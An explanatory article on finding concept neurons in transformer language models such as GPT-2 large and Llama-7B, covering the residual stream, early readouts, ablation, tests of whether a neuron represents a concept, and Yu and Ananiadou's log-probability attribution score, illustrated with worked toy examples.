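# Concept neurons in transformer language models

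## Neurons and how a transformer turns them into predictions

A concept neuron is a single unit inside a language model whose activity, across many different inputs, correlates with a concept that people can recognise, such as hate speech or gender. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Most current ones use a design called the transformer, and even a modest transformer contains a hundred thousand neurons or more. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, look for concept neurons partly to learn where a model represents a concept and partly to reduce the influence of unwanted concepts.

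*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) tested how well GPT-2 large could predict the last token of Wikipedia comments that annotators had labelled hateful. If the last word of one comment is a slur and the model predicts it correctly, some neurons must have raised the probability of that word. Those neurons may represent hate in general, in which case they should also matter in hateful comments with different wording and endings. Or they may only have helped to produce this word after this phrase. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* describes a neuron with a similarly narrow effect, neuron 892 in layer 31, which is most active where the next token is " an". Distinguishing between the two possibilities requires knowing what one neuron contributes to one prediction, and most of that calculation is simple arithmetic.

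### Tokens and the residual stream

GPT-2 cuts text into tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 words and word pieces. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which in GPT-2 large is a list of 1,280 numbers. A stack of layers then modifies the vector at every position. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, and each part adds its output to the vector already there. For layer l, with A for the attention output and F for the feed-forward output,

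h_l = h_(l−1) + A_l + F_l

This running vector is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions by taking a weighted mixture of what the stream holds at the current and earlier tokens and adding it to the stream at the current token. This lets a name at the start of a comment affect the prediction at its end.

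### The feed-forward layer as a sum of neurons

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Its input x is the residual stream at that position once attention has made its addition (in GPT-2, a normalisation step rescales the vector first). Textbooks usually write the layer as two matrix multiplications with a non-linear function σ in between. The same computation, written out one hidden unit at a time and leaving out constant bias terms, is

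F = Σ m_k v_k, with m_k = σ(u_k · x)

where k runs over the neurons of the layer. Each neuron has three parts.

The input weights u_k are one row of the first matrix, a vector as long as x. The dot product u_k · x is large when x points in much the same direction as u_k, so the input weights determine which inputs activate the neuron. The function σ turns the dot product into the activation m_k, a single number. ReLU, a common choice for σ, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function. The output weights v_k are one column of the second matrix, a vector as long as the residual stream. The neuron multiplies v_k by the activation and adds the result to the stream. For example, a ReLU neuron adds nothing if the dot product is −2 and adds three times v_k if it is 3. Both u_k and v_k stay fixed after training, so only the activation varies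 between texts.

This view of the layer comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who credit Sukhbaatar and colleagues with noticing the similarity a year earlier. A key-value memory compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a mixture of their corresponding values. The feed-forward layer does almost the same, except that its mixing weights need not add up to one. What are here called input weights, output weights and activations are therefore also known as keys, values and memory coefficients. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, instead use "subkey", "subvalue" and "coefficient score". The view is still in use, and the same sum appears, with the biases restored, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

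Geva, Schuster and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. They linked a neuron in the first layer to text ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last to television shows. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned surface wording, while those in the upper layers more often concerned a topic. These results give some support to the search for neurons that represent a concept such as hate, but the students saw only the strongest examples for each neuron, and they found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

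In the same experiments, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active on a typical input. Geva and colleagues compared the top-scoring word from the whole layer's output with the top-scoring word from each neuron's output weights. In every layer, for at least about 68% of inputs, the layer's word matched none of the neurons' words. A layer's prediction therefore usually comes from the sum of its neurons' outputs rather than from any single neuron.

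GPT-2 large has 36 layers with 5,120 feed-forward neurons each, for a total of 184,320. The number of neurons per layer is four times the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 large is small by current standards. Llama-7B, released in 2023, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, for a total of 352,256.

### Other things called neurons

The word "neuron" has no settled meaning in this literature. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use it for a single dimension of any component's output. By that definition, the output of each BERT-base layer has 768 neurons, which are the coordinates of the hidden state, called the residual stream here. Yu and Ananiadou count the feed-forward units as neurons and add "attention neurons", which they get by splitting each attention head's output in a similar way.

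A feed-forward neuron has its own input and output weights, and σ acts on it individually, whereas a coordinate of the residual stream has no weights or nonlinearity of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Coordinate 300 would then hold something else, so there is less reason to expect it to mean anything by itself. From here on, "neuron" means a feed-forward unit unless a study under discussion uses the word differently.

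### From the final vector to a probability

After the last layer, the model takes the residual stream at the last position, normalises it, and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for every item in the vocabulary. Each token gets a raw score, its logit, which is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For a token w with logit z_w,

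p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. The log-probability is then log p(w) = z_w − log Σ exp(z_j). The whole procedure, from normalisation to probabilities, is the readout.

The second term of the log-probability is easy to overlook. It ties each token's probability to the logits of all the others, so the effect of a neuron on a word depends on what it does to the competition. Yu and Ananiadou show this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits start at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose that a neuron adds a fixed amount to each logit (which ignores the normalisation step):

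| Added to the four logits | New logits | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 7, 4, 5, 6 | 0.64, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | −5, 0, 1, 2 | 0.00, 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |

In the second row, the last token's logit rises by 1 but its probability falls, because the first token's logit rises more. In the third row, every logit rises by another 3 and the probabilities stay the same. The fourth row doubles the neuron's activation relative to the second, and the first token's probability goes from 0.20 to 0.64. The last row reverses the sign of the activation, and the probability of the token the neuron previously promoted falls to almost zero.

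Such changes are easier to break into parts using log-probabilities. Between the first two rows, the first token's log-probability rises by 1.81, from about −3.44 to −1.63. The increase in its own logit added 3, and the growth of the sum over all tokens subtracted 1.19.

### Reading out early, and reading out one neuron

The output matrix can also be applied to vectors from the middle of the model, because the residual stream has the same length at every depth. The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, under the name "logit lens", and found that middle layers often yield sensible guesses which later layers refine. For a passage containing "an aut", the guess at an intermediate layer was "oreceptor", before the model arrived at the correct "oregressive". The post also explains why the method could have failed. A network could rotate its vectors at each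 layer and still compute the same function, but the output matrix would then produce gibberish at every layer except the last. Transformers are unlikely to do this because each layer only adds to the existing vector.

A neuron adds m_k v_k to the stream, so multiplying v_k by the output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are the ones the neuron promotes when it is active. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The ranking of words depends on v_k alone, so one can compute it without running the model on any text. The activation m_k determines how strongly the neuron promotes those words on a given input. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promotes "which",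 "whose", "whom" and "where".

Those examples were hand-picked, but the same study also sampled 120 neurons from a 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students searched each neuron's top 30 words for themes shared by at least four words. About 37% of the words fitted a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. The lists therefore carry information, although the students could find no theme for well over half of the words. The study treats the 37% as an underestimate because word fragments are hard to judge without context (a single neuron took 8.5 minutes on average). That seems fair, but the 16% for random vectors shows that people also find themes where there are none.

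There is some evidence that the word lists also reflect how neurons affect the model's behaviour. The researchers went through the lists by hand, chose ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3, a fairly high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic text from language models, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

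### What an early readout leaves out

An early readout skips all later layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula in which the model's output is the readout of the sum of h_l and everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero. This loses little for a neuron near the top of the model. But a neuron in layer 5 may affect the output mainly by writing a direction into the stream that neurons in layer 20 respond to, and that direction need not resemble any word.

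The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which may be one reason so much neuron research uses that model, but according to Belrose and colleagues it does badly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just received. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family was 0.0068 bits. To address this, they developed the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer and applies it before the readout. A more recent method, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the later layers with their average linear effect over a thousand prompts.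 Even with this lens, roughly the first third of the model yields mostly noise.

Single neurons show the same trend with depth. In 2020, Geva, Schuster and colleagues checked whether the word that a neuron in the Wikipedia model promotes most is the word that comes next in the text that activates the neuron most. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 upwards the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times above chance. The 2022 study found themed word lists at every depth, but a shared theme is a looser test than a correct next word.

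A word list can also fail to show what a neuron in the last layers does. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) examines "entropy neurons", which have unusually large weights and act through the final normalisation. These neurons change the normalisation's scale to shrink all the logits together, which makes the model less certain without promoting any particular word.

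### Switching a neuron off

Ablation is the more direct way to learn what a neuron does. Sajjad and colleagues define it as clamping the neuron to zero, or to some other fixed value, and observing the change in the network's performance. Since the neuron's contribution is the product m_k v_k, zeroing the activation has the same effect as zeroing the output weights. Kavuri and colleagues do the latter, zeroing the neuron's column of output weights. The later layers then compute with the altered stream, so the change in the final prediction includes the indirect effects that an early readout leaves out.

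Setting a neuron to zero still means choosing a value for its activation. If the activation is normally around 2, later layers may depend on that value, and zeroing it puts the model in a state that was rare in training. Some of the damage would then come from this unusual state and be weak evidence about the neuron's subject. Belrose and colleagues raise the same worry about setting the contributions of whole layers to zero.

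The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse for the " an" neuron. They ran the model on a prompt that calls for " an" and on an altered prompt, then copied the neuron's activation from the first run into the second. Copying that one number restored 50% of the original difference between the logits of " an" and " a", while copying the entire feed-forward layer restored 49%.

Zeroing one neuron and rerunning the model on the hateful comment shows how far the log-probability of the slur falls. A large fall means that the neuron helped to produce that word in that sentence. This isn't enough to show that it is a neuron for hate, since the neuron for " an" would pass the same test on any sentence where " an" comes next. Testing every neuron this way would take 184,320 reruns of GPT-2 large for a single prediction.

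## What makes a neuron responsible for a concept

Ablating a neuron on a single hateful comment is a local method, in Sajjad and colleagues' terms. It describes the neuron's role in that one example, which may differ from its role over a large body of text. The claim that a neuron encodes hate speech is global. It covers every text, hateful or not, so it has no definite meaning until someone decides which texts count as hate speech.

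In practice, a concept is a labelled class of inputs. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues describes it loosely as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as ending in "ed" or naming a city. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), which studies image models, defines a concept as a function c(x), the probability that input x contains the concept. With human labels, c(x) is either 1 or 0. The class can be as narrow as one fact, as with the "knowledge neurons" that some researchers look for. How annotators label the inputs affects which neurons researchers find. If annotators mark most swearing as hateful, a neuron for profanity will look like a neuron for hate.

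A single example cannot show which concept a neuron responds to, because the example belongs to many classes at once. In the survey's sample sentence, "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", the word "receives" ends in "s", is a present-tense verb and opens a verb phrase. A neuron that activates on "receives" might respond to any of these properties, or only to the word itself.

Four tests help determine whether a neuron is responsible for a concept. Breadth means that the neuron responds to varied instances of the concept. Selectivity means that it does not respond to other text, including text that uses the same words in another role. Use means that changing the neuron changes behaviour related to the concept. Stability means that repeating the search with new examples identifies the same neuron. A neuron that raised the probability of one word in one sentence has passed only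 a weak version of the use test.

The concept may also have no neuron of its own. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which each learn a single concept, from group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination. Suppose one neuron responds to direct address, another to animal names and a third to anger. None of them responds specifically to insults, but together they may identify "you pig" as an insult fairly well.

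### Breadth and selectivity

Neurons that seem to represent a concept often don't respond to the full range of its examples. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the highest-scoring descriptions. For each, they had a language model produce 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron.

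On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions (breadth), and 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the descriptions (selectivity). Huang and colleagues call these measures precision and recall, respectively, because they treat the description as a prediction about the neuron. Studies that treat the neuron as a predictor of the concept swap the two terms. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, which makes a high breadth score easier to reach and a high selectivity score harder.

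The individual failures are odd. A neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for four-digit years responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

High scores can hide such gaps because the original researchers computed them from five top-activating texts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron described as "year 2000 and 2001" that responds only to 2000. The error shows up only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, five random texts will reveal the error about 0.5% of the time.

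How selective a neuron appears for a concept depends on which examples without that concept are in the dataset. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a search for a neuron that represents politicians. If the dataset contains only names of people, some of them politicians, a neuron that responds to all political content will pass the test. If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron that responds to people in general will pass, since few random tokens refer to anyone.

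Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, deal with this by choosing near misses on purpose. To check an image neuron for golden retrievers, they would show it other breeds of dog, such as the pembroke, because silence on pictures of other animals would fit either breed. Their score is

s(c) = P[ f(x₁) > f(x₂) ]

where f is the activation, x₁ is a random example of the concept and x₂ a random non-example. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what chance would give. Other studies use average precision, which also rewards a neuron for ranking examples above non-examples. For hate speech, good near misses would include news reports that quote a slur, angry comments that attack nobody's identity, and polite comments about the groups that hateful comments usually target.

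A neuron that fails a test for its labeled concept may represent a different one. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a neuron with high breadth and low selectivity is either polysemantic or tracks something more general than the label. One with high selectivity and low breadth may track something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French text.

### Groups pass more easily

The same tests apply to a group of neurons if one treats a weighted sum of their activations as a single unit. Some concepts seem to need more neurons than others. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that interjections, for example, are localised in relatively few neurons. However, the weights are adjustable, and a weighted sum with enough of them can fit almost anything.

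Huang and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines breadth and selectivity into one number between 0 and 1. With weights fitted to the data, the score for neurons that matched a description rose from 0.60 for one neuron to 0.73 for sixteen. For randomly chosen neurons it rose from 0.29 to 0.69, so sixteen random neurons did nearly as well as sixteen that supposedly represented the concept.

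*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for parts of speech in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. A classifier given 30 random neurons averaged 81% accuracy, and one given 100 averaged 92%. With neurons chosen by the best selection method in that comparison, accuracy was 95% and 98%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a group of neurons is responsible for a concept, unless the group clearly beats a random group of the same size.

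### Detecting a concept and promoting its words

A neuron's input weights and output weights are separate vectors, and the feed-forward formula doesn't require them to relate to the same concept. A neuron can activate on insults without directly affecting the probability of insulting words, while another can make insulting words more likely even when its input contains no insult.

The two roles also differ in timing. A neuron that helps to predict an insult must be active before the insult appears, perhaps after "you are such a", while one that detects the insult can only become active once the word is there.

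*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares a neuron's input and output weights using their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A simple neuron that detects the prediction "review" strengthens that prediction if its cosine is near 1 (enrichment), weakens it if the cosine is near −1 (depletion), and writes something different if the cosine is near 0. At values in between, a neuron can write something related to what it detects, such as "Dublin" after detecting "Ireland".

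In all 12 models they examined, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Late neurons thus tend to weaken what they detect, so switching off a selective one could make the concept's words more likely. The models, which include versions of Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have two input vectors instead of one. When a gated neuron's activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output weights. Because the activation can be strongly negative, the same neuron can have opposite effects on different texts.

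Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found the same separation in features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most under the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how far boosting the feature raises the probability of a listed token after a neutral prompt.

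One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B had an input score of 0.82 for "primary" and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers boosted it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Boosting it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

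Few features scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in between scored low on both. The features in between may still represent specific concepts, because the input score is high only when a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. A feature that detects Ireland and promotes "Dublin" would have a low input score even though it detects Ireland.

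### Information the model encodes and information it uses

A model's neurons may hold information that doesn't affect its predictions. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) calls information about an attribute "encoded" if a classifier can recover it from the neurons, and "used" if changing the neurons changes only that attribute in the model's predictions. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts as a success, but changing it to "prepared" does not, because the verb changes too.

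Their main experiments used a multilingual version of BERT, and their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream rather than feed-forward units. They ranked the 768 coordinates in several ways. The ranking that picked the best small sets of neurons for a classifier generally did worst when they changed the neurons. A simple ranking by difference in average activation usually did worse with classifiers but best when they changed the neurons. A good classifier score is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses those neurons. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, make the same distinction. They also subtract the classifier's score on a control task, in which each word has a random label, to remove the part of the score that can come from memorising words.

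Information can be present in a model without affecting its output, for several reasons. Later layers may not use the direction that carries it, or other neurons may carry the same signal, so that losing one makes no difference. The information may also be in a form that the readout cannot pick up. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts of this last kind, where adding the concept's direction to the residual stream had no effect on the output. Across 24 concept families, the effect of adding a direction correlated strongly with how well the concept aligned with the output matrix (0.86 to 0.90).

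It is also easy to conclude too quickly that a model doesn't use certain neurons, because zeroing them can have little effect even when changing them in another way has a large one. In an experiment on grammatical gender in Spanish, Antverg and Belinkov zeroed the 50 top-ranked neurons in layer 2, and the model made errors on 1% of words. When they instead moved the same neurons towards their average values for the opposite gender, the error rate rose to 49%, and in 37% of all predictions the model produced the right word with the wrong gender.

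### Stability

A neuron can also top the ranking by luck. Yan and colleagues check for this with the bootstrap. They draw many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, repeat the whole analysis on each, and count how often each answer comes back. They start from a neuron and look for its concept, but the same procedure works for finding a concept's neuron.

They also calculate how much data a reliable score requires. For a separation score like the one Hoang and colleagues use, with n examples of which a share ρ contains the concept, the measured value lies within

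√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1−ρ)n) )

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. To be within 0.05 with 95% confidence, this formula asks for about 3,000 examples if half of them contain the concept. If only one in a thousand does, it asks for about 740,000. The formula gives a guarantee, so fewer examples may do in practice, but the cost of rare concepts is real.

Searching many neurons makes the problem worse, since some will score well by chance. Yan and colleagues correct for testing many candidate concepts by dividing δ by the number of concepts. Dividing δ by the number of neurons in GPT-2 large, 184,320, raises the number of examples needed from 3,000 to roughly 12,600.

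### Four invented neurons

The table below gives the highest activation of each of four made-up neurons in each of six short texts. The concept is insult, and the first three texts are insults. The last two rows show how much ablating each neuron lowers the average log-probability of the correct next word in a larger set of texts, first where that word is an insult and then where it isn't.

| Text | A | B | C | D |
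|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You pig" | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| "He is such an idiot" | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| "Nobody would miss you" | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| "The farmer fed the pig" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| "She is such a good friend" | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| "The train leaves at nine" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| *Fall for insulting next words* | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| *Fall for other next words* | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

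Neuron A responds to the word "pig". It misses two of the three insults and is just as active when "pig" means the farm animal, so it fails on breadth and selectivity. Its separation score is 0.50, calculated by comparing every insult with every non-insult and counting ties as half. Without the farm sentence, the score would be 0.67, so a dataset that lacks near misses like this one overstates how well a single-word neuron detects the concept.

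Neuron B responds to all three insults, including the one that contains no rude word, and barely activates elsewhere. Its separation score is 1. Ablating it makes insults less likely without affecting other words.

Neuron C is active on everything, so it passes on breadth, but its separation score is 0.50. Ablating it causes the table's largest fall for insulting words, but an even larger fall for other words, so the damage is not specific to insults.

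Neuron D is active after "such a" and "such an", and its output weights promote "idiot", "pig" and "moron". It separates insults from other texts barely better than chance (0.56), yet ablating it mainly affects insults. It therefore promotes insulting words without detecting insults. A researcher would choose D if they read only the word lists, C if they looked only at how much ablation suppresses insulting words, and B if they compared activations.

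To test whether the choice of neuron is stable, a researcher could draw one insult and one other text and pick the neuron with the largest difference in activation. This method picks B in five of the nine possible pairs, and A and D in two each. With two insults and two other texts, it picks B in all nine possible samples.

However, B's activations don't show its effect. If the 0.6 in its column were 0.0, the six numbers above it could stay the same, and B would still encode insults, but with no evidence that the model uses it.

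### Whether selectivity is enough

Researchers disagree about whether that version of B would still be a concept neuron. One common view is that it would, and Yan and colleagues cite a practical criterion that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. One argument for this view is redundancy. If ten neurons carry the same signal, zeroing any one of them may change nothing, but it would be strange to conclude that none of them represents the concept. The result of a causal test also depends on choices that have little to do with the neuron, such as the task and the replacement value. The Spanish gender experiment shows how much the replacement value can matter.

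Huang and colleagues require more, at least when the goal is to find where a model stores a concept in order to edit it. Their causal test uses prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on this prompt but replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They found no task on which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, likewise consider tests of a unit's effect on the output the most rigorous, and note that most automated measures are still correlational.

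Huang and colleagues' experiments also provide some support for selectivity. On most tasks, neurons they chose using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much causal effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had far more, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect. Selectivity therefore predicted causal effect in these experiments, but only for sets of hundreds of neurons.

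The name should probably depend on the purpose. A broad and selective neuron is enough for monitoring whether a model has registered a hateful input, and "detector" describes it well. Calling a neuron responsible for hateful output, or switching it off to reduce such output, requires evidence of a causal effect. It is harder to say how large that effect must be. Huang and colleagues required full control of the answer, which no single neuron had. If a shift in probability is enough, the neuron for " an" and D both qualify easily.

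## Scoring neurons by their effect on a single prediction

Yu and Ananiadou wanted to rank the neurons of GPT-2 large on 1,350 sentences. Ablation would have taken about 249 million reruns, so they designed a score that needs only one ordinary run per sentence. Later concept-level work, including that of Kavuri and colleagues, built on this score.

### What the causal methods cost

Activation patching, also called causal tracing, copies a neuron's activation from one prompt's run into another's. The neuron for " an" was tested this way. Each neuron needs its own rerun, and its effect can differ between token positions. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

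Integrated gradients uses rates of change instead of reruns. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. Since this rate may vary along the way, the method raises the neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value m_k in S equal steps. It then averages the gradient of the answer's probability p over those steps and multiplies by m_k:

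score = m_k · (1/S) Σ ∂p/∂m, taken at m = (s/S) · m_k for s = 1, …, S

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) used 20 steps to look for neurons in BERT-base that express single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. BERT-base has only 36,864 feed-forward neurons, but the search took an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, with each fact phrased in about nine ways. At that rate, searching for all 27,738 facts in the dataset would take more than four days.

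Scoring neurons takes much longer in larger models. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed several methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Patching every neuron in one layer, for one prompt, took between 53 and 125 seconds depending on the task. Integrated gradients with four steps took about 73 seconds for 256 of those neurons, because each neuron needed its own series of gradients. Faster versions change the activations of many neurons at once, but they still need a pass through the model for every step.

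### The gain in log-probability

Yu and Ananiadou avoid the reruns by relying on the fact that layers only add to the residual stream. They run the model once and keep the stream and the activations at the last position. Let x be the stream just before a feed-forward layer adds its output, and let v be one neuron's contribution, its activation times its output weights. The neuron's importance for the predicted word w is

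Imp(v) = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

where p(w | x) is the probability of w when one applies the readout directly to x. The score therefore compares two early readouts, one with the neuron's contribution and one without it. No later layer runs again. The readouts aren't free, but in GPT-2 large each takes only about a twelfth of the work of running the model on one token.

In the earlier four-word example, the neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores 1.81 for the first word, meaning it multiplies that word's probability by about six. It scores −0.19 for the fourth word, whose probability falls.

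If the neuron's activation doubles, so that it adds 6, 2, 2 and 2, the score is 3.00. This is well short of double the original score because the first word now has a probability of 0.64 and so makes up much of the softmax total. For the same reason, two identical neurons in the same layer would each score 1.81, for a sum of 3.62, although together they raise the log-probability by only 3.00. Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score that roughly adds up across parts of the model, so that they could compare whole layers as well as neurons, but this example suggests that the sum can differ considerably from the combined effect.

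The logarithm affects which neurons come out on top. Suppose that the logits start at 4, 2, 3 and 1, so that the first word already has a probability of 0.64. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 now raises it to 0.93:

| Starting logits | Probability of first word | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.81 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0.64 to 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

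Ranking by the gain in probability would favour the neuron in the second row, where the word was already likely. The correct word usually becomes likely only near the end of a transformer, so this ranking also favours neurons in the last layers. In Llama-7B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31, Yu and Ananiadou found that the gain in probability selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, while the gain in log-probability selected them from layers 17 to 31.

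To see why, Yu and Ananiadou moved from the model's initial vector to its final one in 60 equal steps and measured the answer's probability at each step. The log-probability rose roughly linearly over the first 40 steps, while the probability rose mostly in the last 20. Because the log-probability curve flattens towards the end, the score probably understates the effect of neurons in the deepest layers. They suggest this weakness as a place to look for a better score.

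### Why activations and word lists mislead

A neuron with a large activation adds a lot to the stream, but it doesn't necessarily make the word in question more likely. A neuron that adds 1, 1, 1 and 3 to the starting logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores −1.63 for the first word. It could have the same activation as the neuron that scores 1.81.

The words a neuron promotes most are more informative, but a neuron with "Paris" at the top of its list contributes nothing to a prediction when its activation is zero. Dividing the activation by the word's position in the list helps, but it doesn't account for how strongly the neuron promotes competing words or how likely the answer already was. One of the scores below uses the size of the activation without its sign, so a neuron that pushes "Paris" down can score as high as one that pushes it up.

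Yu and Ananiadou tested their score against seven alternatives. They took TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept the sentences for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely words and ranked above every other answer of its kind. That left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they used each score to pick ten feed-forward neurons, set those neurons' parameters to zero and reran the model. The table gives the average probability of the correct word afterwards.

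| Score used to pick ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| *No neurons zeroed* | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Gain in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's contribution alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Gain in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Size of activation × 1/rank of the word | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1/rank of the word in the neuron's list | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of output weights | 7.1% | 21.3% |
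| Size of activation × length of output weights | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Zeroing ten well-chosen neurons in GPT-2 large, about 0.005% of its feed-forward neurons, halved the probability of the correct word. Zeroing the ten with the largest activations instead made the correct word slightly more likely in both models, perhaps because many of those neurons were promoting competing words.

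Dai and colleagues had found much the same in BERT. Zeroing the neurons they picked by activation lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.47% on average, compared with 29.03% for neurons picked by integrated gradients. Picking by activation also often gave the same neurons for unrelated facts. It gave about four neurons per fact, and two facts of different kinds shared 1.92 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for integrated gradients.

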